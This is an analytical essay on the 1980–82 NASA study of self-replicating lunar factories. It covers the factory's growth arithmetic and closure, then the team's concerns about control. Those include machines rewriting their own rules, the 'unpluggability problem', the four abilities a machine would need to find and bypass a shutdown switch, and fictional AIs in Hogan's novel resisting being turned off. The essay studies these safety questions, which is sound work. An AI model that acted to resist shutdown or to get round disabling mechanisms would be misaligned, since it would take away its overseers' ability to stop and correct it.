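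The team gave several reasons for choosing 100 tons. It was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. It lay between Freitas's earlier estimate of 433 tons for a self-copying space probe and other people's estimates of 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that copied only part of themselves. At that mass, some of the equipment was also close to its minimum practical size. But the team acknowledged that Frosch had been using the figure in public since 1979. The team started with that figure and then had to show, through its design, that 100 tons was reasonable.

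The team added up the parts of a seed factory that could make 100 tons of its own components in a working year. The total mass came to between 63 and 146 tons, and the power requirement to between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. The factory would also need about 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which the team thought was within the reach of existing or foreseeable computers. The workshops for making parts might weigh anything from 137 kilograms to 20 tons. The electronics plant was put at 3 tons, with no figures for its power or computing needs. The team called its numbers crude and the design a proof of principle.

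### How fast it would grow

The team took one year as its working assumption for the replication time, for much the same reasons it had chosen 100 tons. If the first year is spent unpacking and the number of units then doubles every year, there are N = 2ᵀ⁻¹ seed-sized units after T years, each producing 100 tons a year. After 10 years, 512 units would be producing a total of 51,200 tons a year.

The team's best-known figures are much higher. It wrote that output could reach about a million tons a year in just 10 years, and 4 billion tons in 18, roughly the annual industrial output of the whole world. These come from a faster kind of growth, in which all the existing machines work together on the next one. A hundred factories could then finish the hundred-and-first in about a hundredth of a year and put it to work at once. The team's formula for reaching N units was

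T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

which multiplies the number of units by about 2.7 each year instead of 2.

The headline numbers are in working years, and the team's own table counts two calendar years for each, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon is in darkness half the time. A million tons a year in "just 10 years" therefore means 20 calendar years. Doubling takes two calendar years, and the Woods Hole order would take about 23, plus two for setting up, which is longer than the workshop had promised.

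The other problem is an error in the formula. If the first year is spent unpacking, there is only one factory to build the second, which takes a full year rather than half of one. All the figures in the column are therefore about a year early. Correcting this reduces output after 10 working years from 1.2 million tons a year to about 455,000. When growth is this fast, small errors in timing cause large errors in output, but they make little difference to the general conclusion that a self-copying factory would soon outgrow any ordinary one.

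### How much of itself the factory could make

All of these figures are based on the assumption of closure, meaning that the factory can supply everything it needs to copy itself. The team divided closure into matter, energy and information, and asked whether the factory could make each component at all, make enough of it, and make it fast enough.

A self-replicating factory is hard to design because every machine needs other machines to make its parts. Suppose a factory has n parts, and making each one requires equipment that adds r new parts on average. Those parts require more equipment in turn, so the full list contains n × (1 + r + r² + …) parts. If r is less than 1, the total is n/(1 − r) and a closed factory is possible. At r = 0.5 the full list is twice as long as the original, and at r = 0.9 ten times as long. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The team stated this condition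 but did not estimate r.

Instead it relied on a general argument from von Tiesenhausen and Darbro. All the world's machines are made from a finite number of kinds of part, using a finite number of operations, so a finite set of machines can make every part. Industry on Earth proves this, since people and machines together make all their own machines. But the argument gives no estimate of the set's weight, which could be 100 tons or 100 million. The plan depended on the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy", and the team admitted that nobody knew it.

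The team did calculate closure for raw materials. For each chemical element, it asked how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of new factory. This is the extraction ratio,

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the fraction of the factory that consists of the element, I is the fraction of the soil that does, and E is the efficiency of extraction, which the team set at 93 per cent for everything. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram for its iron. Carbon makes up only about 0.01 per cent. A factory that was just 1 per cent carbon would need over 100 kilograms of soil to get it. If the same soil can supply all the elements in turn, the scarcest one sets the total.

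The results depended on how many elements the factory used:

| Composition of the factory | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of materials that American industry uses | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| "Demandite", an average of the non-fuel materials people use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's own estimate for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, the factory could get more than 90 per cent of its materials by processing only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram obtained. The last few per cent would be expensive to produce, so the team suggested that it might be cheaper to import 5 to 10 per cent from Earth, as "vitamins". Earlier studies of space manufacturing had reached a similar figure, with imports consisting of light but hard-to-make items such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

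Even this small concession affects the economics, because self-replication was supposed to solve the problem of launch costs. Five per cent of a 100-ton factory is 5 tons. Twelve doublings produce 4,095 new factories, and supplying each with 5 tons of vitamins means launching about 20,000 tons from Earth, 200 times the weight of the original seed.

The calculation also covers only chemical elements, so the 90 per cent figure estimates how much of the factory's material the Moon could supply, not how much of itself the factory could build. Lunar soil is about 20 per cent silicon, for example, so silicon counts as closed even if the factory can't make computer chips from it. The team had a step-by-step method for finding gaps in what the factory could make and adding machines to fill them. It described the method as workable in theory but cumbersome, and noted that each new machine could create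 further gaps.

### The development plan

The team wanted NASA to start at once with a simple demonstration on Earth. Freitas and Merkle describe three stages:

1. A computer with one or more robot arms assembles another computer and another set of arms from large ready-made pieces, such as circuit boards and complete joints.
2. The robot learns to build those pieces from smaller ones, including individual chips, motors, bearings and gears. Engineers would add these techniques one at a time over a long period.
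3. The robot builds the machines that make the parts, such as a machine for cutting gears. This leads to a factory that people operate from a distance, and later to one that runs itself.

*Feasibility* describes a four-phase version of the plan. In Phase A, a robot builds a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy must then build another. The team called this second step the "Fertility Test" because it shows that the copy has inherited the ability to reproduce. In Phase B, the robot also makes other useful things. In Phase C, it receives only metal bars, ingots and sheets, and has to make all the parts, including those for the machines that make parts. In Phase D, it receives only soil and ore. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than the first two, and Phase D to be the hardest of all.

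*Self-replicating systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980) proposed a 20-year programme of development and demonstration, which would have ended around 2000. This fits the team's recommendation, in *Conclusions and Recommendations*, that NASA build a lunar factory to begin work "early in the next century". The team said engineers could begin a tentative design straight away, but the final design would have to wait for the first results of the demonstrations. It also asked for more study of the social, political, military and economic consequences. Frosch had left by the time the final report came out in 1982, and his successors did not fund the plan.

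Participants in the full summer study listed six groups of technologies for missions in 2000–2010: information systems with their own model of the world, learning and forming hypotheses, communication with people in ordinary language, manufacturing in space, robots and remotely operated machines, and computer science in general. For each group, they asked what existed, what the goal was and what would have to happen to reach it.

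A satellite watching the Earth would carry a world model, which was a map of places such as stretches of land or ocean, with a record of how each normally looks to the satellite's sensors. It could then send down a few numbers for each place instead of thousands of image points. The satellite for Titan had a harder task, because scientists knew almost nothing about Titan and the satellite would have to build the model itself from what it observed. NASA scheduled a primitive version of the world model for 1990 and a demonstration on an independent satellite for 1994.

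### Was "the next several decades" a fair estimate?

The team treated advanced AI and self-replicating machines as imminent together, but the evidence for them was very different.

A proof had shown that self-replication was logically possible, and a few simple physical devices from the late 1950s had copied themselves in highly specialised surroundings. There was also evidence from real factories. In a conference paper on the lunar design, Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a line at the American company Ingersoll-Rand on which six computer-controlled machine tools could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran the line, while manual production would have needed about 30 machines and 30 operators. In Japan, Fujitsu Fanuc had announced a plant in which robots would make other robots with only 100 supervisory staff, and a government study had listed "self-reproduction"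 among the goals for unmanned factories.

These examples support the early phases of the plan much better than the later ones. The Ingersoll-Rand line cut metal under the control of an IBM computer, which it could not have made. The Fanuc plant was automating the manufacture of robots, which is a long way from refining their metal and producing their chips. The team's evidence included no factory that was closing those gaps, or even narrowing them quickly.

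The team also set itself a low standard. Freitas and Zachary wrote that the necessary technologies did not have to exist, but should "at least be conceivable" given a dedicated research effort over the next two decades. Meeting that standard would show that a well-funded programme might succeed, but not that it would, or that anyone would pay for it. Several decades was a reasonable estimate of how long a serious effort might take to produce a partly self-copying factory, with people supervising it and chips arriving from Earth. The team had no good grounds for predicting when a factory could make everything itself.

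The case for AI was weaker. The summer study worked backwards from missions to the technology they would require, which is a useful way to plan research but isn't evidence that the technology will exist by the year it is needed. Hardware was improving quickly, but nobody yet knew how to make a machine that could learn on its own, and experts disagreed about whether AI would take a few decades or much longer.

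The two forecasts were connected because a fully independent factory would need a good deal of AI to deal with breakdowns and surprises. But the team pointed out that a factory could replicate without that much AI. People on Earth could control it directly, or leave routine work to its computer and supervise the rest, or people living on the Moon could help it reproduce. Direct control from Earth would be awkward. The Sagan group thought it worked easily only when signals took a tenth of a second or less, and signals take over a second to reach the Moon. But it was possible, and it made a self-copying factory much more likely within the team's time frame. It also meant the factory would stop growing if people stopped sending it instructions and parts.

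## The NASA team's questions about keeping control, 1980–1982

The four men who designed the lunar factory also considered whether people could keep control of machines like it. Their discussion takes up only a few pages of the final report, under the heading of human evolution, but it goes beyond Good's remarks on the subject because the team tried to work out which abilities would let a machine resist its owners.

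### The argument from imminence

Set out in steps, the team's reason for raising the subject was:

1. When people build large systems that they understand imperfectly and have no experience of, it is prudent to ask whether those systems could threaten human survival.
2. Advanced AI and self-replicating machines are systems of this kind, and either could conceivably become a threat without the other.
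3. Both are imminent, meaning that they will arrive within the next several decades.
4. The dangers are therefore a practical matter, and people must begin to examine them.

"Conceivably" is a weak word, and the team did not estimate how likely the threat was. The argument is worth taking seriously because the team mentioned survival, which brings in Good's 1970 argument from the size of the stakes, and the team added the date.

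The team's estimate of when the machines would arrive could not by itself show that work on control was urgent, because urgency also depends on how long that work would take. If the machines will arrive in A years and learning to control them takes C years, the work must begin within A − C years. If the machines are 30 years away and the research takes 5, people can wait 25 years. If the research takes 30 years, they have to start at once, and if it takes 50, they are already late. The team gave a rough figure for A and none for C. A more distant technology could be just as urgent if it were hard enough to control.

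The closer a machine is to being built, the more people are likely to know about its design, and the more likely research on controlling it is to be useful. McCarthy thought in 1973 that it was too early to do much about control. Even with a nearer date in mind, the team was hardly better placed than he had been, because it knew so little about putting common sense into a robot.

Most of the team's conclusions don't depend on when the machines arrive. The team wanted AI researchers to achieve some abilities before others, and it wanted people to study the dangers before they came to rely on the machines. Both demands make sense whether the machines are 20 years away or 200. On switching machines off, the team wrote that research was imperative if there was "even the slightest possibility" of a machine defeating human attempts to stop it, which is Good's argument from stakes. Only the team's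 claim that the subject had stopped being theoretical required the machines to be imminent.

### The bulldozer driver

The team's first example was a machine that does exactly what it is told, like a strong but "literal-minded idiot" who is told to drive a bulldozer into a parking lot and does so even though the lot is full of cars. As examples of this literal-mindedness, the team gave Private Zero, a soldier in the comic strip *Beetle Bailey*, and the computers of 1980.

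The driver means no harm and obeys his order, but he causes the damage because the person who gave it left out a condition they took for granted. The team therefore wanted machines intelligent enough to do what is good for people even when people forget to specify it. It added that people might not always know how to define "good". That problem is harder than the one in the example, where everybody agrees that the driver should not crush the cars and common sense would tell him so. Common sense helps much less when people disagree about what is good or have never thought about it, and the team suggested no remedy for such cases.

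James Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), which the team cited a few paragraphs later, opens with a similar mistake. Tani (2015) describes the scene in *未来の二つの顔*, a review of the Japanese edition. People on the Moon ask a computer network to remove an unwanted hill. They expect it to send earth-moving machines, but it finds a quicker way and bombards the hill with a mass driver, a launcher built to throw ore into space. The hero, computer scientist Raymond Dyer, remarks that any problem is easy to solve without constraints, and gives the example of ridding a cat of fleas by putting the cat in an incinerator.

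The team may have had this scene in mind, though it gave no source for the bulldozer. The bulldozer driver is too stupid to see what is wrong with his orders, whereas the missing condition is so dangerous in Hogan's story because the network is good at solving problems. The team's remedy was to make machines more intelligent, but Hogan's example suggests that this could make matters worse unless the machines also learn what people take for granted.

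### Asimov's Three Laws

The team used the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction as a short statement of what people needed from their machines. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. The team called the laws an "excellent prescription of what is required but not of how to accomplish it".

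It then listed four conditions that it considered necessary for the laws to hold:

1. The robot may not injure a human being.
2. It must use common sense.
3. It must be intelligent.
4. It must be conscious.

The team argued that nobody could list every way of harming a person, but that a robot with these four properties would protect people as well as it could. If it did injure somebody, it would be because neither the robot nor its makers had foreseen the danger. The robot would see its error at once and, unlike most people, never make the same kind of mistake again.

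The list doesn't explain how to accomplish the laws, because its first condition repeats the opening of the First Law. The other conditions describe a capable mind, but a capable mind may not care about people, as some human beings show. The team left out the most important step, which is how to make the robot want to avoid injuring anyone. Learning from mistakes is also little use against the danger the team began with, because a mistake that threatens human survival may leave nobody to benefit from the lesson.

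The four conditions also omit obedience, which affects whether people can switch a robot off. In Asimov's scheme, a robot must obey an order to shut itself down, because obedience ranks above self-protection. But if the robot believes that somebody will come to harm in its absence, the First Law requires it to stay on. A robot that doubted people could look after themselves could nearly always find a reason to stay on. The team didn't discuss this case.

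### Why consciousness had to come last

The team thought it distinctly possible that common sense, intelligence and consciousness would arise spontaneously as computers became more complex and more widespread. People would then be involved in "a totally uncontrolled experiment". The result could be catastrophic if a machine became conscious before it met the other three conditions, so AI researchers had to make sure that consciousness came last.

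This was one of the team's firmest demands, but the reasons for it were poor. Programmers had tried and failed for decades to give computers common sense, so it was odd to expect it to appear by accident. The team offered no evidence that complexity alone would produce it. And if consciousness could arise by itself at an unknown time, researchers could not ensure that it came last, only hurry to finish everything else before it did.

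The team also did not define consciousness or explain why it would make a machine dangerous. A conscious machine without intelligence would presumably be like a simple animal, and would threaten nobody unless it controlled something powerful. The bulldozer driver would do the same damage if he were unconscious, and Good had imagined a society of unconscious machines replacing humanity altogether.

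The demand makes more sense if "consciousness" means having goals of one's own, especially the goal of staying in operation. It is then a warning not to give a machine such goals before it can sensibly weigh them against people's interests. The team may have meant something like this, since it later put consciousness, goal-directed behaviour and free will in a single entry on a list of research topics.

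The team cited Hogan's novel for the remark about an uncontrolled experiment. In the novel, a computer network called TITAN manages much of life on Earth, and experts cannot rule out that it will develop a drive to survive and come to see people as a threat. Dyer suggests testing this on a space station with its own small society and a more advanced network. A survival drive might take years to appear, and the test would prove little if none did. The scientists therefore build one in from the start, then attack the system to see how well it can defend itself.

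They also agree in advance what the result will mean. If people can still deactivate the system whatever it does, TITAN can safely keep growing. If the system devises an "unpullable plug", the risk is unacceptable. As a last resort, people can destroy the whole station, according to the publisher's summary of the reprint, *Cyber Rogues* (Hogan, 2015).

Tani thinks Hogan was at ease with scientific reasoning because he had worked for the computer manufacturer DEC in the 1970s. Hogan's novel is not evidence about real machines, but it described a way to study control by experiment, by isolating the machine and giving it a test that it could fail. The team did not propose anything similar.

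### Rules that a machine could rewrite

Having listed its four conditions, the team explained why they might not be enough. A machine that can reproduce and survive in surroundings that nobody has prepared for it must probably be able to change its own programs. It might then "program around" any rule of behaviour, including the Three Laws. The team considered several safeguards and doubted them all:

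| Safeguard | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Put the rules in the machine's program | The machine can rewrite its program |
| Build the goals into hardware that software can't alter | Clever enough software can get round such hardware in a large, complex system, and a machine that can repair itself can probably rewire itself |
| Spread this hardware through the machine, so that the machine can't understand all of it at once | The machine may manage to understand it anyway |
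| Leave the hardware out of the machine's stored description of itself | The machine can find it by inspecting its own structure, as Laing's designs for self-inspecting machines show |

Leaving the hardware out of the description has another flaw, which the team did not mention. In von Neumann's notation, suppose that the parent consists of A + B + C plus a lock L that enforces the rules, while its tape describes only A + B + C. What it produces is

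(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C),

and the lock disappears after one generation. People could fit a new lock to every machine by hand, but then the factory would no longer reproduce without them. Or the parent could copy itself by inspection, as Laing proposed. In that case it would have to find the lock in order to copy it, so the lock could not stay hidden.

The team concluded that nobody could logically rule out an intelligent self-replicating machine altering its built-in "commandments" if it was "desirous of doing so". The objections in the table all concern the machine's abilities, but this conclusion also depends heavily on its desires. A machine whose strongest aim was to avoid harming people would have a good reason to keep that aim, since removing it would make harm more likely. The desire to change the rules would have to come from somewhere else, such as a conflicting goal, something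 the machine had learned, or a fault.

The team looked for an absolute guarantee and decided that one was nearly impossible for any self-replicating machine with common sense, intelligence and consciousness. It pointed out that the same is true of people, who can still learn right from wrong. The team thought machines could learn this too, along with the reasons for different codes of behaviour, and would probably follow a moral standard more faithfully than people do.

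The team gave no evidence for this optimism, which is hard to reconcile with its argument that a machine could rewrite its built-in rules. Such a machine could presumably rewrite the rules it had learned, too. Teaching is an improvement only if the machine comes to accept the reasons behind the rules and so doesn't want to change them. The teachers would also need to know what "good" means, and the team had said that people might not always know.

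### The unpluggability problem

If nobody can guarantee good behaviour, people need a way to stop a machine that behaves badly. The team wrote that many people who distrusted computers took comfort in the thought that "we can always pull out the plug". It called its doubts about this the unpluggability problem.

Some of the team's doubts about switching machines off came from the way a society comes to depend on its machines and institutions. The team asked whether anyone could "unplug" all the computers in use in 1980, or the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions. Undoing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people. People could still switch such systems off, but that would do more harm than leaving them on.

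The team also worried about the machines themselves. An intelligent machine might learn to stop people from pulling its plug, just as people learn to defend themselves against other people. The team cited Frank George's *Machine takeover* (1977) for this comparison. George wanted to draw attention to changes that society was going through without noticing. Will's review of the book, also titled *Machine Takeover* (1978), shows that George had two main fears. One was that large, poorly protected databases would make blackmail possible. The other was that artificial intelligence would take over the world and that the result would be totalitarian.

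George believed all the components of an intelligent machine already existed in principle and somebody only had to put them together. His claim that advanced AI was imminent was stronger than NASA's, because the summer study's participants thought some components were still missing. Will, who worked at IBM, wrote that George "wanders off base" on this point and referred readers to Dreyfus and other authors. He also complained that George had overlooked the home computer, which might make society more democratic.

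The team said that more study was needed on whether it was advisable, or even necessary, for people to keep ultimate control. If people did want control, it asked, could designers put a switch inside a self-replicating machine that would let somebody outside interrupt it, and that the machine could not bypass by reprogramming or rebuilding itself? It then rephrased the question as whether it is impossible to build a machine that nobody can unplug.

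Whether a reliable switch is possible is a different question from whether an unpluggable machine is possible. Even if a reliable switch is possible, a careless or hostile designer can still build a machine without one. To show that unpluggable machines are impossible, the team would have had to prove that every machine anyone could build has a switch that works. A good switch design would therefore solve only part of the problem, because somebody would also have to make sure that everyone used it.

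The team also asked only about a switch inside the machine. A sceptic in Hogan's novel argues that a machine can never stop people from turning it off if its main power runs through a hand-operated switch. This arrangement is sensible for a computer in a building, but a solar-powered factory on the Moon would generate its own electricity. The team wrote elsewhere that a signal from Earth could "easily" cut a factory's main power, but the equipment that received the signal would be inside the factory. The factory would have to maintain this equipment and make the equivalent part for each of its copies.

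The team also reasoned that as machines become more complex, each person understands a smaller share of how they work. A machine that works alone may also need "primitive survival instincts" and the ability to repair itself. This gave machines the motive that was missing from Good's account. Engineers might build in a desire to stay switched on because an unattended factory has to look after itself.

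At some point such a machine might be too clever for people to defeat. The team therefore asked how simple a machine could be and still discover and get around a disabling mechanism inside itself. This new question was more useful to an engineer, because a clear answer would give a level of complexity to stay below.

The team said that it had reached no firm conclusions. But it listed four abilities that the machine would need at least, citing a personal communication from Jerry Gravander, one of the people who coordinated the summer study's technology assessment:

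1. *Concept formation*, or "abduction", which means reasoning from evidence to a likely explanation. A machine that knows nothing about the switch must guess that one exists, perhaps because it keeps stopping for no apparent reason.
2. *Self-inspection*, to find the switch.
3. *Automatic programming*, to write new instructions that avoid it.
4. *Reconfiguration*, to change its own hardware, especially if the switch is a physical one.

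The team wrote that a machine lacking any one of these probably could not work out how to prevent its own deactivation. Whether a machine with all four could do so was "an urgent subject for further research".

If the claim is right, designers can keep the switch working by leaving out one of the four abilities. But a self-replicating factory needs most of them. It has to inspect and rebuild itself to make repairs, and the team had already argued that it must be able to reprogram itself. The only ability left to omit is concept formation, which the computers of 1980 lacked, though participants in the summer study had put learning and forming hypotheses on their list of technologies for future missions. The team did not note that, by its own reasoning, NASA would be working to supply the last ability a machine needed to become impossible to unplug.

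### Are the four abilities necessary?

The team did not prove that the machine would need all four abilities. An ability is necessary only if the machine could not stay switched on without it, so a single example of a way to stay on without one of the four would refute the claim.

A machine that lacks one of the abilities on the team's list might still be impossible to switch off in practice. In Good's 1970 story, the machine stays on by giving advice about who should operate it, which takes an understanding of people but no ability to inspect or rebuild itself. The Social Security Administration has none of the abilities, yet it is also hard to unplug. The team could fairly have replied that neither case involves getting round a mechanism inside a machine, but then the list covers only one way in which something can be hard to switch off.

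Hogan's novel contains a counterexample that does involve the machine's own parts. An engineer demonstrates a factory machine that small flying robots repair. When somebody removes a component, the machine stops until a robot flies over and replaces it. A sceptic then removes a component and disconnects the cable through which a supervising computer would detect the fault. One robot tests the machine, another searches it with cameras, and a third reconnects the cable.

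The system has no survival drive at this stage and no information that anyone is trying to stop it. It treats each stoppage as a breakdown and undoes the sabotage through routine repair. This takes some ability to inspect itself and rebuild, but no new concepts or programs. The robots are fictional, but a self-maintaining lunar factory would need something like them. To keep a shutdown switch working, the factory's designers would have to ensure that the repair system could tell a deliberate stop from a fault.

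A copying error could have the same effect as repair. If it disabled the switch in a few factories, only those would still be running after a shutdown. This would be a form of natural selection, which the team discussed separately.

There may also be more than one "simplest" unpluggable machine. Suppose one machine can keep itself switched on with Gravander's four abilities, and another can do so with concept formation, a knowledge of people and the power to persuade them. Neither is simpler than the other, because each has abilities the other lacks. An ability is necessary only if every such minimal set includes it. These two sets share only concept formation, and the repair robots show that a machine can sometimes do without that too. Each new way of staying on can only shorten the list of necessary abilities. Gravander's four abilities are therefore best read as describing one route, which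 a machine might take if nobody had told it about the switch and it had no one to persuade.

The list also leaves out motive and opportunity. In another test in the novel, researchers tell a program to give one set of tasks priority but build in an instinct to do a different set. After 20 hours, the program has reversed its priorities and is ignoring commands to stop. The researchers can still turn off the power because the program cannot reach the switch. A machine with all four of the abilities on the team's list could also be unable to reach its power switch.

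### Did the team propose research on control?

The Replicating Systems Concepts Team called the study of these questions "imperative", but *Realization*, the part of its final report that contains the plan of work, has almost nothing about them.

The report includes a draft announcement inviting researchers to apply for NASA money in 24 areas. The unpluggability problem could have fitted under "command and control of large-scale systems" or under the entry on consciousness, goal-directed behaviour and free will, but the announcement does not mention switching machines off. Applicants were to stress how their work would help to build the lunar factory, which would have made it awkward to propose research on how to stop it. Work in another area, fault-tolerant systems, could have made the problem harder, since a factory that keeps working despite damage is also more difficult to disable.

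The team made more detailed plans for its first demonstration, in which a robot would assemble a copy of itself from ready-made pieces. It expected the project to take about five years and cost between $5 million and $50 million. After assembling the second robot, the first would plug in the new robot's power cord, copy its own software onto a disk, put the disk into the new robot's computer and press the start button. The second robot would then be autonomous.

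The work for this demonstration had 17 steps, and none tested whether people could stop the robots. The team could easily have added such a test by unplugging the second robot to see whether the first treated this as an unfinished job and plugged it back in. The closest thing in the plan was an order to the robots to take one another apart and return the pieces to the store, so that the team could repeat the demonstration. The team also insisted that the robots interact only in ways that a human observer could see. This might have helped people to supervise them, but the team's reason was that the audience should see parents and offspring, not a single system getting bigger.

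The plan included some practical precautions. The Replicating Systems Concepts Team recommended keeping the first mission fairly close to Earth, partly so that people could intervene if necessary, and thought that independent self-replicating machines might be undesirable on Earth itself. *Conclusions and Recommendations* specified a lunar factory that people could reprogram remotely, which would let them control it as long as it accepted the new program. But the team also wanted its machines to resist corrupting commands from outside, so a factory would need a reliable way to distinguish its owner's shutdown order from an enemy's.

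In its last recommendation, the team referred NASA to an appendix of open questions. These include whether people might stop understanding what very advanced machines were doing, and whether the machines' interests might diverge from human ones. The appendix does not include the question the team had called urgent, whether the four abilities were enough to make a machine unpluggable. The team also asked which forms of machine intelligence AI researchers were neglecting that a fully independent factory might need. Its suggestions included self-awareness and "survival motives", which are much like the properties it had warned about.

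The team's 20-year schedule ran up to a system ready for operation, but no part of it included work on control. Leaving control out of the early work was excusable, because the team had only about seven weeks and a pair of robot arms following a fixed program could not have resisted anyone. But the team also observed in the plan that "inventions and breakthroughs are notoriously hard to schedule in advance". If so, nobody could know how long learning to control such machines would take, and the safest time to begin was at the start of the programme.

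## What the NASA team expected of populations of machines

Besides the unpluggability problem, which concerned a single clever machine, the NASA team worried that large numbers of simple machines could do harm just by multiplying. It suggested several ways to limit their numbers and considered how natural selection might change their behaviour if they copied themselves for many generations.

### Artificial plants

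The American mathematician Edward Moore had raised the problem of numbers a quarter of a century earlier in *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), which Freitas and Merkle call the first known proposal for putting self-replicating machines to practical use. Moore imagined a solar-powered machine on the seashore that would extract magnesium and other elements from the air, water and sand, and build copies of itself. The copies would migrate like lemmings to a place where people could harvest them for their materials. Later models might operate on the open ocean, in deserts or in Antarctica.

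Moore wanted the number of plants to double every six months to a year. He pointed out that with yearly doubling, one plant would become more than a billion in 30 years, and that without limits the plants would soon fill the oceans and the continents. He saw a need for international controls, and he expected ecologists to worry about competition with natural plants for sunlight. He guessed that the design might take five or ten years and cost $50 million to $75 million if existing chemistry was good enough, but that it could take decades if it wasn't.

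The NASA team retold the story with a floating barge that multiplies into millions within "a few years". Moore's figures imply slower growth, with a million machines after 10 to 20 years. The team also reported Freeman Dyson's objections. So many machines would often collide, and the wrecks would pile up along the coast and endanger ships. Other machines could eat the wrecks, but they would need a reliable way to recognise a dead machine, and somebody would have to decide who owned it. In 1972 Dyson had suggested that people might prefer to have corals and oysters collect the minerals more quietly.

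*Applications*, another section of the team's report, describes a legal safeguard for Dyson's self-copying desert power station. Congress would license the machines only if each one kept a record of the original landscape and restored it on leaving the site. The team's own reason for keeping replicators off the Earth was that a compact, uncontrolled one could compete with people for space and energy, or smother them in its waste.

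### Counters and power cuts

The number of factories would depend on how much people wanted to make and how soon. To hold the population to that number, the team proposed a generation counter, an instruction to stop after a fixed number of rounds of copying. Each factory would subtract one from the count and pass the result to its copy. The team was not very worried about controlling the population, since it thought engineers would have enough trouble keeping the factories replicating at all.

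But a factory has to copy the counter along with everything else, and the copy may be faulty. The team did not estimate how often this would happen, so the calculation here is only an illustration and not the team's own. Suppose one copy in a million has no working counter, and the population doubles 20 times. The expected number of failures is

(2²⁰ − 1) × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1.05,

or about one uncontrolled line. The chance of at least one is about 65 per cent. Nobody would notice anything until the other factories stopped. The faulty line would then carry on, and after another 20 doublings it would have a million members of its own.

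Stopping after 10 doublings instead of 20 reduces the chance to about one in a thousand. Adding a second, independent counter reduces the chance over 20 doublings to about one in 50,000. It would be about one in a million if a copy had to lose both counters at once, but a factory that has lost one counter passes on the loss, and any of its descendants can then lose the other.

Living cells have a counter of this kind. The protective caps on human chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter each time a cell divides, until the cell stops dividing after about 50 divisions (Ellery 2022, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*). Cancer cells can escape this limit by producing an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada who is developing a self-replicating machine for the Moon, concludes that machines with counters would be vulnerable to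 the same sort of runaway growth.

The NASA team thought a company might sell "mule" factories, which could manufacture goods but lacked some program or process needed to reproduce. It expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would let these factories reproduce, and it doubted that any government or company could hold back the spread of the technology for long.

The team's second safeguard was to let people on Earth cut the power by radio to one factory, a group or all of them. The team thought this would be easier than stopping a living thing, because a factory has a central power supply, while every cell in an organism produces its own energy. In case the receiver failed, designers could reverse the arrangement, so that a machine stops unless it keeps receiving a signal. Freitas and Merkle give the example of televised robot fights, whose rules required a robot's weapons and motors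 to lose power within a second after its transmitter stopped sending. On the Moon, this arrangement would stop production every time the radio failed.

People can also control a population through its supplies. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), proposed a lunar machine that needs salt from Earth, because the Moon has very little sodium or chlorine. If people stopped sending salt, replication would stop, whatever had happened to the machines' programs. This is a stronger safeguard than a switch inside the machine, but it works only as long as the machines can't find a substitute, and it means giving up full closure.

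### Why small machines were more worrying

The team was much less confident about replicators weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons. It wrote that once there were enough of them, it might become "almost physically impossible" for people to keep any control. It didn't explain in detail why size mattered so much, but smaller machines would be more numerous for the same total mass. A million tons would make 10,000 factories of 100 tons each, or 10 million machines of 100 kilograms each. If one copy in a million loses its counter, the factories would have about a 1 per cent chance of producing an uncontrolled line, while the small machines would produce about ten. Each small machine would probably also carry its own power supply, so there would be no main switch to turn them all off.

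Unfortunately, small machines are also attractive to build. Moore noted that the energy needed to make a machine rises with its volume, but the sunlight it collects rises only with its area. A solar-powered replicator should therefore be small, or at least very thin, to reproduce quickly.

The team borrowed ideas from ecology for these machines. One was to make them sensitive to crowding, so that when there were too many in one place, they might become infertile, shut down, report to a centre for disassembly, or even fight or dismantle one another. This would limit their density but not their total number, because machines at the edge of the population would go on multiplying as long as they had empty ground or ocean to spread into.

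### Could predators contain them?

The other idea was to build predator machines. Some might attack only one kind of machine, while a "universal destructor" would take apart any foreign machine it encountered, store the parts and record the information the machine had held. The team claimed that a linearly growing supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population if destruction was far faster than replication.

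The team did no calculation to support this. Suppose that people build *a* predators a year, starting from none, and that each can destroy at most *k* machines a year. If N is the number of replicators and *r* is their growth rate, then at best

dN/dt = rN − kat.

Starting from N₀ replicators, the solution is

N(t) = (N₀ − ka/r²)eʳᵗ + (ka/r²)(1 + rt).

The exponential term eventually outweighs the other, so the predators can win only if N₀ is less than ka/r². If the replicators double every year, *r* is about 0.69. With 10 new predators a year, each destroying 100 machines a year, the limit is about 2,080:

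| Replicators when the first predators arrive | Result if every predator always works at full speed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | None left after a little over 2 years |
| 2,000 | The number rises to about 6,700, then falls to zero after about 7 years |
| 4,000 | More than 70,000 after 5 years, and still growing |

Starting a year late can therefore decide the outcome. The limit also falls with the square of the growth rate, so it would be only about 130 if the replicators doubled every three months.

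The team would be right if each predator destroyed a fixed share of the population every year, however large the population was. Even a slow linear supply of predators would then eventually overcome the population's growth. This assumption might be realistic if predators spent nearly all their time searching, because prey is easier to find when there is more of it. But the team wanted predators to take machines apart carefully enough to save the parts and the information, and the assumption fails once that work takes up their time. Predators that copied themselves could keep up with their prey, but then people would need a way to limit the predators.

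### Natural selection among machines

The team expected factories left alone for long periods to become a varied population. The factories would have to find their own materials, decide when to copy themselves, repair one another and dismantle machines that were causing trouble. Copies built for new surroundings would differ from their parents. The team thought biologists' explanations of animal behaviour might then begin to apply, and called the subject machine sociobiology.

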